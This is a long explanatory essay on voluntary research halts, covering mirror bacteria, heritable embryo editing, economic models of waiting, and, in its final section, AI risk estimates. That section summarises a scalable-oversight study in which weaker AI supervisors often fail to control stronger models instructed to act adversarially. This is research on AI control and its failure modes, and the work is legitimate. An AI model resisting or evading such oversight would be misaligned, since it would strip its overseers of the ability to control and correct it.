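Biologists are trying to stop work towards mirror life before anyone has made a mirror organism. Most estimates put the ability to make one 10 to 30 years away. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making one, argued that nobody should do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had halted.

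### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a person's hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Louis Pasteur discovered this property, called chirality or handedness, in the late 1840s. All known life makes its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones, and nobody knows why.

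Handedness matters because the molecules in living things work by fitting together. As *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) puts it, a right hand cannot properly shake a left hand. Similarly, an enzyme that cuts up an ordinary protein may be unable to bind the mirror version. Inside a mirror cell, every part would be reversed, so the parts would fit one another as well as they do in an ordinary cell. A mirror bacterium would therefore be as tough or as weak as the bacterium it copied, and would differ only in how it interacted with the rest of life.

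Evolution could not have produced a mirror bacterium, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse the handedness of all a cell's large molecules at once. As far as anyone knows, no animal or plant has ever been exposed to one, so biologists lack the kind of evidence that cosmic rays gave physicists about colliders.

### Why mirror bacteria might be hard to stop

The 38 scientists set out the danger in a 299-page technical report and a short article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The article starts from the fact that bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and that a healthy animal's immune system clears them. But the immune system recognises invaders largely with handed molecules, which might not fit a mirror bacterium. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting that immune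 cells must do before they can display pieces of an invader, and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

If these defences failed, a mirror bacterium could multiply inside the body without the special adaptations that ordinary pathogens use. Even a strain with no toxins would be extremely dangerous, according to *Microbial Primer*, an October 2026 introduction to the subject for microbiologists. The same strain might infect many species, because plants and invertebrates also seem to rely on handed molecules to detect microbes, although biologists know less about how these organisms defend themselves.

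Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Food would be their main constraint, because much of what bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for a mirror cell. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these to support growth. They also could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

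They also rejected containment, the solution that let biologists resume recombinant DNA research in 1975. A strain that cannot live outside the laboratory might evolve the ability to do so, and someone else could remove the safeguards or repeat the work without them. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. If that is right, the first success would create most of the risk, even if the researchers were careful, because it would show others that the organism can be made and how to make it.

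### How the builders changed their minds

Earlier enthusiasts had seen the same isolation from other life as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a 2026 paper on governance, notes that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a system that would neither affect other organisms nor catch their diseases. Church later signed the 2024 warning. By then people had started to ask what an organism would do if nothing could eat it, though the chemistry had not changed.

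A few people had raised the question before. In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror protein, a group at Purdue University pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Hardly anyone followed this up, because such organisms seemed a long way off.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there: "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool." Glass also recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that planned to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported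 related work.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a charitable funder that had been studying catastrophic biological risks, began funding research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, in 2019. Esvelt grew worried about mirror life, and in February 2022 he took the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a flaw in the argument. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he asked. By late 2023 a larger group was treating the danger as a hypothesis and inviting experts to refute it.

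Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined this effort and became convinced the risk was real. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised it herself. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse name Michael Kay, a University of Utah biochemist, as another researcher who abandoned the goal. Glass heard the arguments in early 2024 and at first thought the danger could not be real. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he said. He thought his 20 years of work on artificial cells might have been helping to make a catastrophe possible.

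Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had no mirror project to lose, but his change of mind is the most informative about the science. He was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he considered that immune cells must detect the invader and take hold of it before antibody production begins, and that they do both with handed proteins.

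People who argue against their own research deserve some extra trust, because they have an obvious reason to reach the opposite conclusion. But the concern began with a funder that was looking for possible catastrophes, and it spread from person to person within a fairly small circle. That makes outside checks more valuable, though it does not count against the argument.

### How much is established?

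Biologists are sure about the handedness of life and fairly sure about how some individual mirror molecules behave, but the forecast for a whole mirror organism extrapolates well beyond that knowledge.

| Step in the argument | Support | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immune systems respond weakly | Experiments on mirror proteins; handed receptors on immune cells | Whether a whole bacterium would give itself away through other molecules |
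| The bacterium multiplies in the body | Ordinary bacteria often get into tissue; some nutrients have no handedness | How fast it would grow, and in which hosts |
| Antibiotics fail | Computer simulations | Laboratory tests on mirror versions of the drugs' targets |
| Natural enemies fail | Viruses depend on their host's molecular machinery | Whether microbes that eat bacteria could digest it |
| It spreads through many ecosystems | Comparison with invasive species | Whether it could compete for food |

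Kay, one of the 38, said in a statement reported by IFLScience that there was not yet enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be".

The sceptics dispute different steps of the argument. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and that the alarm was premature. He later put the danger at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants research on it to continue. Other critics point to glycans, sugar chains that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. Glycans occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, some of them on pathogens, and immune systems can recognise both. This objection challenges the first row of the table, on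 which much of the rest depends, but it doesn't yet show that the immune response to a mirror bacterium would be strong enough to clear an infection.

A sceptic can still oppose making the organism. Suppose someone thinks that a released mirror bacterium would have to evade immune systems, then grow well in the body, escape its natural enemies and spread worldwide, and gives it only a one in five chance at each step. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1 in 625 chance of all four. If the worst outcome killed everyone, that would equal about 13 million expected deaths, far above the 120 that Kent thought too many for a particle collider. The real figure could be much lower, and Ellington may well be right that nobody knows enough to calculate it. But someone who doesn't know the odds needs a good reason to take the risk, and the reasons for making mirror bacteria are weak.

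The best outside check so far came in September 2025, when Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which advises on genetic engineering, supported the main findings of the 2024 analysis. The committee reviewed an existing argument, so its agreement makes a mistake in the reasoning less likely but does not replace the missing measurements.

Many of the other discussions have closer ties to the people who gave the warning. Those people founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports work on the risk and receives money from Coefficient Giving, among others. The fund sponsored a workshop at the US National Academies in September 2025. Support from five meetings is weaker evidence than it appears if the same people helped to arrange most of them, though this does not mean that the fund chose the conclusions.

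### From a warning to a funding ban

Participants at the Spirit of Asilomar meeting in February 2025, held fifty years after the recombinant DNA conference, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". In June more than a hundred scientists met in Paris. According to the Institut Pasteur, the scientists and ethicists there concluded that the risks were significant and the benefits limited. Participants at a September meeting in Manchester discussed the harder question of where research should stop. The organisers planned another conference in Singapore for autumn 2026, but no outcome appears to have been published yet.

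UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further than these meetings and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though as an advisory body it cannot impose one. Funders have more direct power, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that Britain's main public funder took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its list of topics with potential for misuse.

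The American ban of July 2026 applies only to federal funding and covers mirror organisms in a footnote. The footnote does not mention the large molecules that researchers would need before they could make such an organism, so the U.S. government has not settled which preparatory work it will fund. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was needed at that stage.

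The latest policy document, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), is still an introduction to the science for officials who may never have heard of mirror life. Glickstein wrote it with four colleagues at the research organisation RAND, and it was published on 17 November. One of the four, the biologist Matthew Nicotra, also signed the 2024 article.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium straight away. He thought everyone could at least agree not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. The delay has probably done little harm so far, since nobody appears to be doing such research. It would matter more if there were still no moratorium when someone wanted to start.

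### Which research should stay legal?

Banning attempts to create mirror life may not be enough to prevent it. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. Chemists have good reasons to make mirror molecules. Mirror drugs may last longer and provoke less of an unwanted immune response because the body's enzymes struggle to break them down. But each new technique for making larger mirror molecules could also bring a mirror cell a little closer.

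Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended banning research whose purpose is to create mirror organisms, and preventing anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggested monitoring sales of some specialised ingredients. They wanted no new limits on ordinary work with mirror molecules, and thought that most research on artificial cells should continue. They aimed to keep several difficult, expensive and slow steps between any laboratory and a mirror bacterium. Those steps form a safety margin like the one nuclear engineers keep below criticality, except that nobody can measure it, and it shrinks as methods improve, even if everyone obeys the rules.

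The main dispute is about mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror one would assemble mirror proteins. Adamala and others would stop research before mirror ribosomes are made because they think too few obstacles to creating a mirror organism would remain afterwards. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, disagrees. He says mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines more efficiently than chemistry does, and that a large gap separates them from a living organism. He considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and wants broader guidelines covering all unnatural molecules that might threaten health.

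Zhu is right that a ribosome cannot reproduce itself or infect anyone, but the disagreement is about what people might later do with one. Fady does not want anyone to make mirror ribosomes, but could accept them in cell-free manufacturing if nobody ever puts one into a cell. A manufacturer could meet that condition in its own factory, but it could not make everyone who read its papers do the same. As permitted work gets closer to producing the organism, its safety depends more on people outside the original group.

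Both sides in this dispute have something at stake. Cuéllar and colleagues, including Relman, warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would make mirror bacteria possible, and ask governments to consult ethicists, civil society and industry as well. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework. Narrow rules would leave more useful chemistry unrestricted, but regulators would have to revise them whenever someone found a way around a forbidden step.

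### Testing the danger from a distance

Under most of these statements, the halt would end if evidence showed that mirror life would be safe, but nobody can collect all of that evidence without making the organism. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* records that experts at a January 2025 meeting called by the UK Government Office for Science noted, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". An equivalent of the 1970s mouse tests of recombinant bacteria would require first making the organism that the halt is meant to prevent.

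Researchers can still test parts of the argument. They can expose immune cells to mirror versions of molecules found on bacterial surfaces and see whether the cells respond. They can also simulate how antibiotics would bind to mirror targets, as Fady and a colleague have done. Their results suggest that few existing drugs would work. Fady's centre has listed further questions and offers grants to answer them, and it says the experiments would not bring mirror life closer. Adamala and colleagues support such studies as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key components.

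If these tests found a strong immune response to several common mirror molecules, they would seriously weaken the case that mirror bacteria could cause a pandemic, because the feared infection depends on the immune system failing to detect the bacterium. A weak response would strengthen that case. Neither result would show how a whole, growing bacterium behaves in a living animal or in soil. Learning more about that would require larger and more complete mirror structures, which the proposed rules forbid. The safe experiments are therefore most useful now, while so few people have done them.

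Because of this limit, the halt is close to permanent, although its supporters describe it as conditional. Esvelt has said that the pause might have to last indefinitely. An indefinite pause seems acceptable for the organism itself, but it would be harder to justify for mirror ribosomes, whose makers could reasonably ask what evidence would ever allow them to proceed.

### Why scientists agreed so early

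Building mirror bacteria would bring few benefits. The most practical reason to build them was to mass-produce mirror molecules, and chemists can now make those molecules in other ways. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the 2024 article, said the other motive is "just that it's a challenge". Scientists learn from difficult projects, but they can choose different ones. The dispute over mirror ribosomes suggests that scientists agreed to stop more easily because they had little to gain, since agreement broke down where a product might be valuable.

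It also helped that mirror bacteria were still a distant prospect. Nobody had one to defend, no company was built on one, and no patient was waiting for a treatment that only one could provide. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast this with January 1946, when governments proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy after the United States had already bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then, giving up the bomb would have meant giving up a proven weapon.

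Only a few groups had been trying to build mirror cells, and much of their money came from public funders. Several leading members of those groups helped write the warning, so the halt did not have to wait for a regulator to find and stop them. It is still impossible to confirm that nobody is working on mirror cells in secret.

None of these advantages is sure to last. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life safely and keep it contained. Cuéllar and colleagues estimated that a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might succeed sooner than the usual estimate of ten years or more. At that price, a refusal by the main funders would stop almost anyone except a government or a very large company. But the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make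 mirror life cheaper and simpler to create (quoted in Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). As the cost falls, more people will be able to attempt it without those funders.

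## When does a halt hold, and when does it produce knowledge?

Heritable editing of human embryos is a good test of a halt that depends on consent, because many people could break the halt and no international body could punish them. Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, but a biologist working with a fertility clinic can already change an embryo's genes, usually with CRISPR, a tool that finds a chosen sequence of DNA and cuts it. Doctors treat some genetic diseases by editing somatic cells, meaning cells other than eggs, sperm and embryos, and the patient's children do not inherit those changes. A change to an early embryo can reach every cell of the child, including the child's own eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

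### One known breach in eleven years

In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, sat on the organising committee. In their statement, published as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers called it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had settled the questions of safety and effectiveness and society had reached a broad consensus about the proposed use. Basic research could go ahead as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

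In November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui told the second summit that twin girls now carried edits meant to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He Jiankui worked in China, whose academy had co-hosted the first summit. The organisers restated their 2015 position in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). The Chinese authorities imprisoned him for three years (Zimmer, 2026). The experiment produced three children in all.

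One known breach in eleven years is a fairly good record for a request nobody could enforce. But the world learned of the twins because He Jiankui wanted it to. An edited child looks like any other, so a more discreet clinic might have escaped notice. National laws and the prison sentence probably deterred people more than the summit statements did. Demand was also low, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one.

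In March 2019, several leading figures in gene editing, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, asked governments for a firmer commitment. Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* describes a voluntary moratorium of about five years, with each country pledging not to allow clinical trials. Countries that met certain conditions could then decide for themselves. MIT Technology Review notes that some signers had also signed the 2015 statement, so they evidently thought it had not been enough.

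No such agreement followed, and in May 2025 three gene-therapy societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) proposes stronger national laws, no funding or academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. These measures would make the halt much easier to enforce. The societies represent people who develop somatic treatments, and they worry that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage trust in the whole field. Their safety concerns may still be valid, but they are asking other people to bear most of the burden.

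A ten-year limit is easy to check, but it does not specify what to find out in the meantime. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, name three problems: a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Laboratory work can help with safety, but it will not settle the other two.

### The companies

The societies repeated their call in November 2025 because companies were entering the field. Fortune (2025) reported that Preventive had raised $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, planned to test its methods on primates before human embryos. Michigan Public (2025) reported that American rules prohibited editing embryos that could become babies, but that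 some observers thought the Trump administration might relax those rules.

Two of the first three start-ups soon closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, and Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict" (Undark, 2026). Tie then launched Origin Genomics, which by September was trying to show that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

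The founder of Preventive also supports heritable editing only if it proves safe. These companies accept the 2015 condition about safety, but no company can meet the condition about consensus, and nobody has said how to measure consensus. If a start-up produced convincing safety data, supporters of the halt would have to defend the halt on ethical grounds alone. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Governments could arrange such oversight more easily before the industry has a product to defend.

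### The cases side by side

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Cost of waiting | Would outsiders see a breach? | Who decides | Scope of the halt | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | One, with a feared German rival | Very high in wartime | Yes, a test is hard to hide | Project leaders | No halt | None on record |
| Nuclear plants | Many | Lower output | Sometimes, on inspection | Regulators | Processes outside the safety limits | A safe design |
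| Particle colliders | One laboratory for each machine | An expensive machine stands idle | Yes | The laboratory and its funders | No halt | A favourable safety report |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few, but rising fast | Low for a few months | Rarely | Biologists | Two types of experiment | Hazards evaluated or containment adequate |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Few | A year's delay | Mainly if published | Influenza researchers | Spread of H5N1 between mammals | Benefits explained, rules reviewed |
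| US funding pause, 2014–17 | At least 14 institutions | Stalled projects | In federal grants, but not elsewhere | White House | Federal money for work on three types of virus | A new review policy |
| US funding suspension, from 2025 | Probably dozens of institutions | Stalled projects, some with little pandemic risk | In federal grants, but not elsewhere | President and agencies | Federal money for a broad class of work | A review body and detailed guidance |
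| Mirror life | None yet | Low, except for mirror ribosomes | Not if the work is secret | Scientists and funders | Making the organism | Convincing evidence of safety |
| Heritable editing | Many | Low for most couples | Rarely | Summits and legislatures | Pregnancies, not laboratory research | Safety and social consensus |

How much people stand to lose by waiting seems to best explain whether they call a halt and whether it holds. People did not halt work on the atomic bomb or the colliders, where they had much to lose from delay. The scientists who called the voluntary halts gave up little, at least at first, and the rules on recombinant DNA came under strain once several teams were racing to produce insulin.

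The number of capable groups is less informative about whether a halt will hold, since many groups could do heritable editing and only one breach is known. But He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, while one comparable breach of the halt on mirror life might endanger most living things. A record of one breach looks good for gene editing but would be a complete failure for mirror bacteria.

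Officials can see the research they fund but little of the privately funded work. The voluntary halts covered more laboratories but had almost no monitoring, so their supporters cannot prove that they held. In both completed gain-of-function pauses, exit conditions that required a procedure, such as writing a policy, were eventually met. Such conditions made the pauses easier to end, but also allowed them to end without anyone knowing much more about the hazard.

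Nine cases are too few to separate these influences. The halts that required researchers to give up the least also tended to be narrow or short, and the scientists who organised the later halts knew about Asilomar and borrowed from it. One could reasonably argue from the same table that a narrow scope matters more than how little researchers have to give up.

### Did anyone want the technologies they gave up?

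If halts hold mainly when little is lost by waiting, they may only stop work that few people wanted. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint and says many need much more analysis. Some of the cases in his essay for Verfassungsblog have little to do with danger. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas also says electric cars lost out in the early 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries seem a simpler explanation.

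He warns that hindsight makes abandoned technologies look unworkable, but this only partly answers the objection that few people wanted them. He finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion behind only "a few" of the decisions. Those few show that restraint is possible, but they are a modest result from such a long list.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) focuses on technologies that seem valuable. One example is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Another is human genetic modification, which countries have barely pursued even without an agreement, although Grace thinks it would make them more competitive. The strep A example is evidence against the claim that people only give up useless things, but it is also a warning, because excessive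 caution may have led to many deaths.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, where Grace works, uses a stricter test. Someone must have had reason to expect a substantial gain but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, studied nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the results and estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much.

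The same summary says it is unclear who could have collected that money. A company could not easily charge for a cooler climate, because everyone would share it, and the actual incentive across the cases might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The best version of the objection is that many restrained technologies may have been valuable to society without being very profitable for anyone in a position to build them.

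Restraint can also make a technology unprofitable. By the summary's estimate, safety regulation multiplied the cost of building American nuclear plants by ten. An embryo-editing company cannot sell its main product where edited pregnancies are illegal, so an investor can't infer much from its lack of profit about what would happen if the law changed.

### What waiting is worth

A halt may be worthwhile even if the work it delays is valuable. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models the choice facing a firm that develops a technology and a regulator who acts for society. As the technology grows, society gains more if it is good and loses more if it is bad, but nobody knows at the start which it is. The firm can increase the technology's scale but can never reduce it.

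Learning by doing, which here means increasing the scale, can interact with learning by waiting, for instance when a side effect appears only after a technology has been in wide use for years. In the model, a benefit next year counts for less than the same benefit now. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but may ignore some of the harm to others or take an unusually large share of the gains.

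A small example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a technology lasts two years and has a 20% chance of being bad. At full scale it gives society 10 units a year if it is good and costs 30 a year if it is bad. Next year's units are worth 0.9 of this year's. Going to full scale at once gives an expected

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

in the first year and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in the second, or 3.8 altogether. The table compares this with four other choices. In both one-tenth trials, the first year reveals whether the technology is bad.

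| First-year choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Wait, and research finds the answer | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale, harm also one-tenth | 0.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale, harm as bad as at full scale | −5.2 | 1.8 | −3.4 |

Waiting with research is the best choice because society can then use the technology if it is good and leave it unused if it is bad. Economists call the benefit of keeping this choice open its option value. Waiting without learning is worse than going straight ahead, because it postpones the gains and leaves the same gamble for later. If the year of research might not find the answer, waiting is better than going ahead only when the chance of success is above about 37%. That threshold is unusually high because a year's wait uses up half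 of the technology's two-year lifetime. For a longer-lived technology, waiting would be justified even if the research were less likely to succeed.

Now suppose the firm bears only a third of the harm. It expects 11.4 units from going ahead at once and 7.2 from waiting, so it will not wait unless someone makes it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm privately knows and however far its interests differ from society's in the ways the model allows. The regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it controlled development itself, and revises the cap as it learns more. The firm may go slower without penalty. In the example, the cap would be zero during the research, then full scale if the technology was good.

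Their proof relies on the firm's eagerness to expand. If the firm chooses to stay below the cap, it probably has worrying information or wants to preserve its own option to stop, and society gains from that caution too. They also show that, when the number of possible scales is finite, no other rule offers the same guarantee and always gives a regulator reason to keep it. If everyone expected the regulator to drop a rule later, the firm would have an incentive to manoeuvre around it, even if the rule looked good today.

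The model leaves out rival firms, and it assumes a regulator who can observe the technology's scale and enforce a cap, neither of which the organisers of the 2015 summit could do. A regulator also needs some estimate of the chance and size of the harm, which is hard to make when nobody has thought of how the harm could happen. The theorem is better evidence for the form a good rule should take than for where to set it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to settle where the limits should be and who should decide them.

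### Halts that bought answers

Koh and Sanguanmoo count new information as the benefit of waiting, and add that delay can also give people time to make a technology safer. Past halts have differed widely in how much they contributed to knowledge or safety. Asilomar led to hazard experiments and the 2014 funding pause led to a risk analysis, while the 2012 influenza pause and the suspension that began in 2025 have contributed little to either.

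Heritable editing has done better because the organisers of the 2015 summit ruled out starting pregnancies with edited embryos but left laboratory research alone. In 2020 Dieter Egli and colleagues at Columbia University tested CRISPR in human embryos made with sperm from men with a mutation in the EYS gene. Studies of this kind revealed that cutting an embryo's DNA can cause large chromosomal abnormalities, a danger far better discovered in laboratory embryos than in children.

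Researchers have since tried base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. A University of Cambridge team used it to study a gene that early embryos need and found that base editing made unintended chromosome damage less likely. The Hastings Center cautions that a recent base-editing study still found changes in the wrong places and embryos in which only some cells carried the edit. The method used to look for stray changes was not the most sensitive available, so there may have been more. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* quotes the study's researchers as saying that moving to patients "remains premature".

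These experiments also bring edited babies closer, since they provide the better safety data and tools that a start-up would need. Supporters of a halt have to accept this if they are sincere about ending it once editing is shown to be safe. If the halt also stopped this research, it would be very hard to end based on evidence.

Opponents of geoengineering object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing because opponents have blocked even small experiments. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Scientists had apparently already been willing to study it. Some opponents may reply that research makes deployment more likely. That is a fair reason to restrict research, but they cannot then treat the lack of safety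 data as an independent argument.

### Hazards that only the next step reveals

Some things cannot be known before the first attempt. No test on embryos or monkeys can show how an edited person will fare at 70, or whether that person's grandchildren will be healthy. Requiring proof of lifelong safety before the first birth would therefore amount to a permanent ban. The same problem affects mirror bacteria and, to a lesser degree, any new drug.

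Researchers can still do everything that is possible without the dangerous step, and many projects will fail at that stage. The last two rows of the worked example apply to the uncertainty that remains. A small trial is nearly as good as waiting for research if it can do only a small amount of harm, but it is the worst choice in the table if it can cause the full harm. Heritable editing is closer to the first case, because an error would harm one child and perhaps that child's descendants, while the first mirror bacterium might be able to spread everywhere. The argument for going on is therefore stronger for heritable editing than for mirror bacteria, though this does not make an edited pregnancy acceptable, since the child cannot consent.

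The case for going ahead would be stronger still if people could undo the step. In the example, suppose a year at full scale reveals whether the technology is good, and society can then switch a bad one off. Going ahead at once would be worth 9.2, more than waiting for research. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways of reversing genetic changes challenge the ban on heritable editing, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversing an edit that went wrong might spare later generations from inheriting it. It would help the first child less, because restoring a DNA sequence would not necessarily repair damage the edit had already done.

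Continuing research also produces knowledge only if someone collects it. He Jiankui told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that the three children were healthy, but Zimmer notes that nobody has independently evaluated them. The experiment put those children at risk, and eight years after it was announced, other scientists have learned almost nothing from it about whether heritable editing is safe.

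## Can AI developers calculate a safety margin as nuclear physicists did?

AI developers learn what a new model can do mainly by building it, so a reliable estimate of the danger beforehand would be very useful to them. In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped to put an upper limit on the risk from particle colliders, urged companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superhuman system before releasing it. He called this probability the "Compton constant". "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Tegmark thought that agreement on a figure among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. He had favoured a halt for some time, and he co-founded the institute that published the 2023 open letter asking for a pause.

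The Compton constant's name comes from the doubtful story that Arthur Compton approved the Trinity test after seeing a tiny calculated chance of igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark and three of his students, who define the constant in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), call the story apocryphal themselves.

### Where the 90% comes from

Tegmark told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would put humanity's survival at risk. The main text of the paper gives no single estimate like this. It studies scalable oversight, a plan in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they do not yet trust. If that works, the stronger AI supervises an even stronger one, and so on.

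Engels and colleagues measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. With a 400-point gap between the first supervisor and the final AI, Engels and colleagues estimated that supervision would succeed 9.4% to 51.7% of the time, depending on the test. In three of their four tests, the estimated failure rate was 86% to 91%, which is presumably the source of the 90%. Supervision failed more often as the gap widened.

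The figure therefore applies only if somebody builds an AI that much stronger than its first supervisor, the AI resists supervision, people rely on weaker AIs to control it, and the tests resemble the real situation. The researchers instructed their models to act as adversaries, so the results don't measure how often an AI would resist without being told to.

The calculation also shows how risk builds up if developers repeat the gamble. Let p be the chance of losing control each time, and τ the time between attempts. The time after which people are as likely as not to have lost control is

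half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With one attempt a year, the half-life is 69 years if p is 1%, less than seven years if p is 10%, and less than four months if p is 90%. Even a developer who thinks 90% is absurd may find the half-life at 10% uncomfortable.

### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Engels and colleagues accept that their tests are simplified. They tested single steps of supervision and combined them mathematically, although in practice one mistake might make the next more likely. The plan they tested may not be the one developers use, either. In a review of safety methods, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight in production. A 90% failure rate for that plan is weak evidence about systems that people control in some other way.

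An explicit calculation is still useful because critics can correct it. Anyone who thinks 90% is too high can name the assumption they reject, change it and publish a new result. LA-602 stated that one of its cross sections was a guess, so physicists could later improve the calculation by substituting a measured value. Expert opinion about AI is much harder to correct, because a bare estimate doesn't show where experts disagree. For example, Engels and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of losing control at 10–20%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible.

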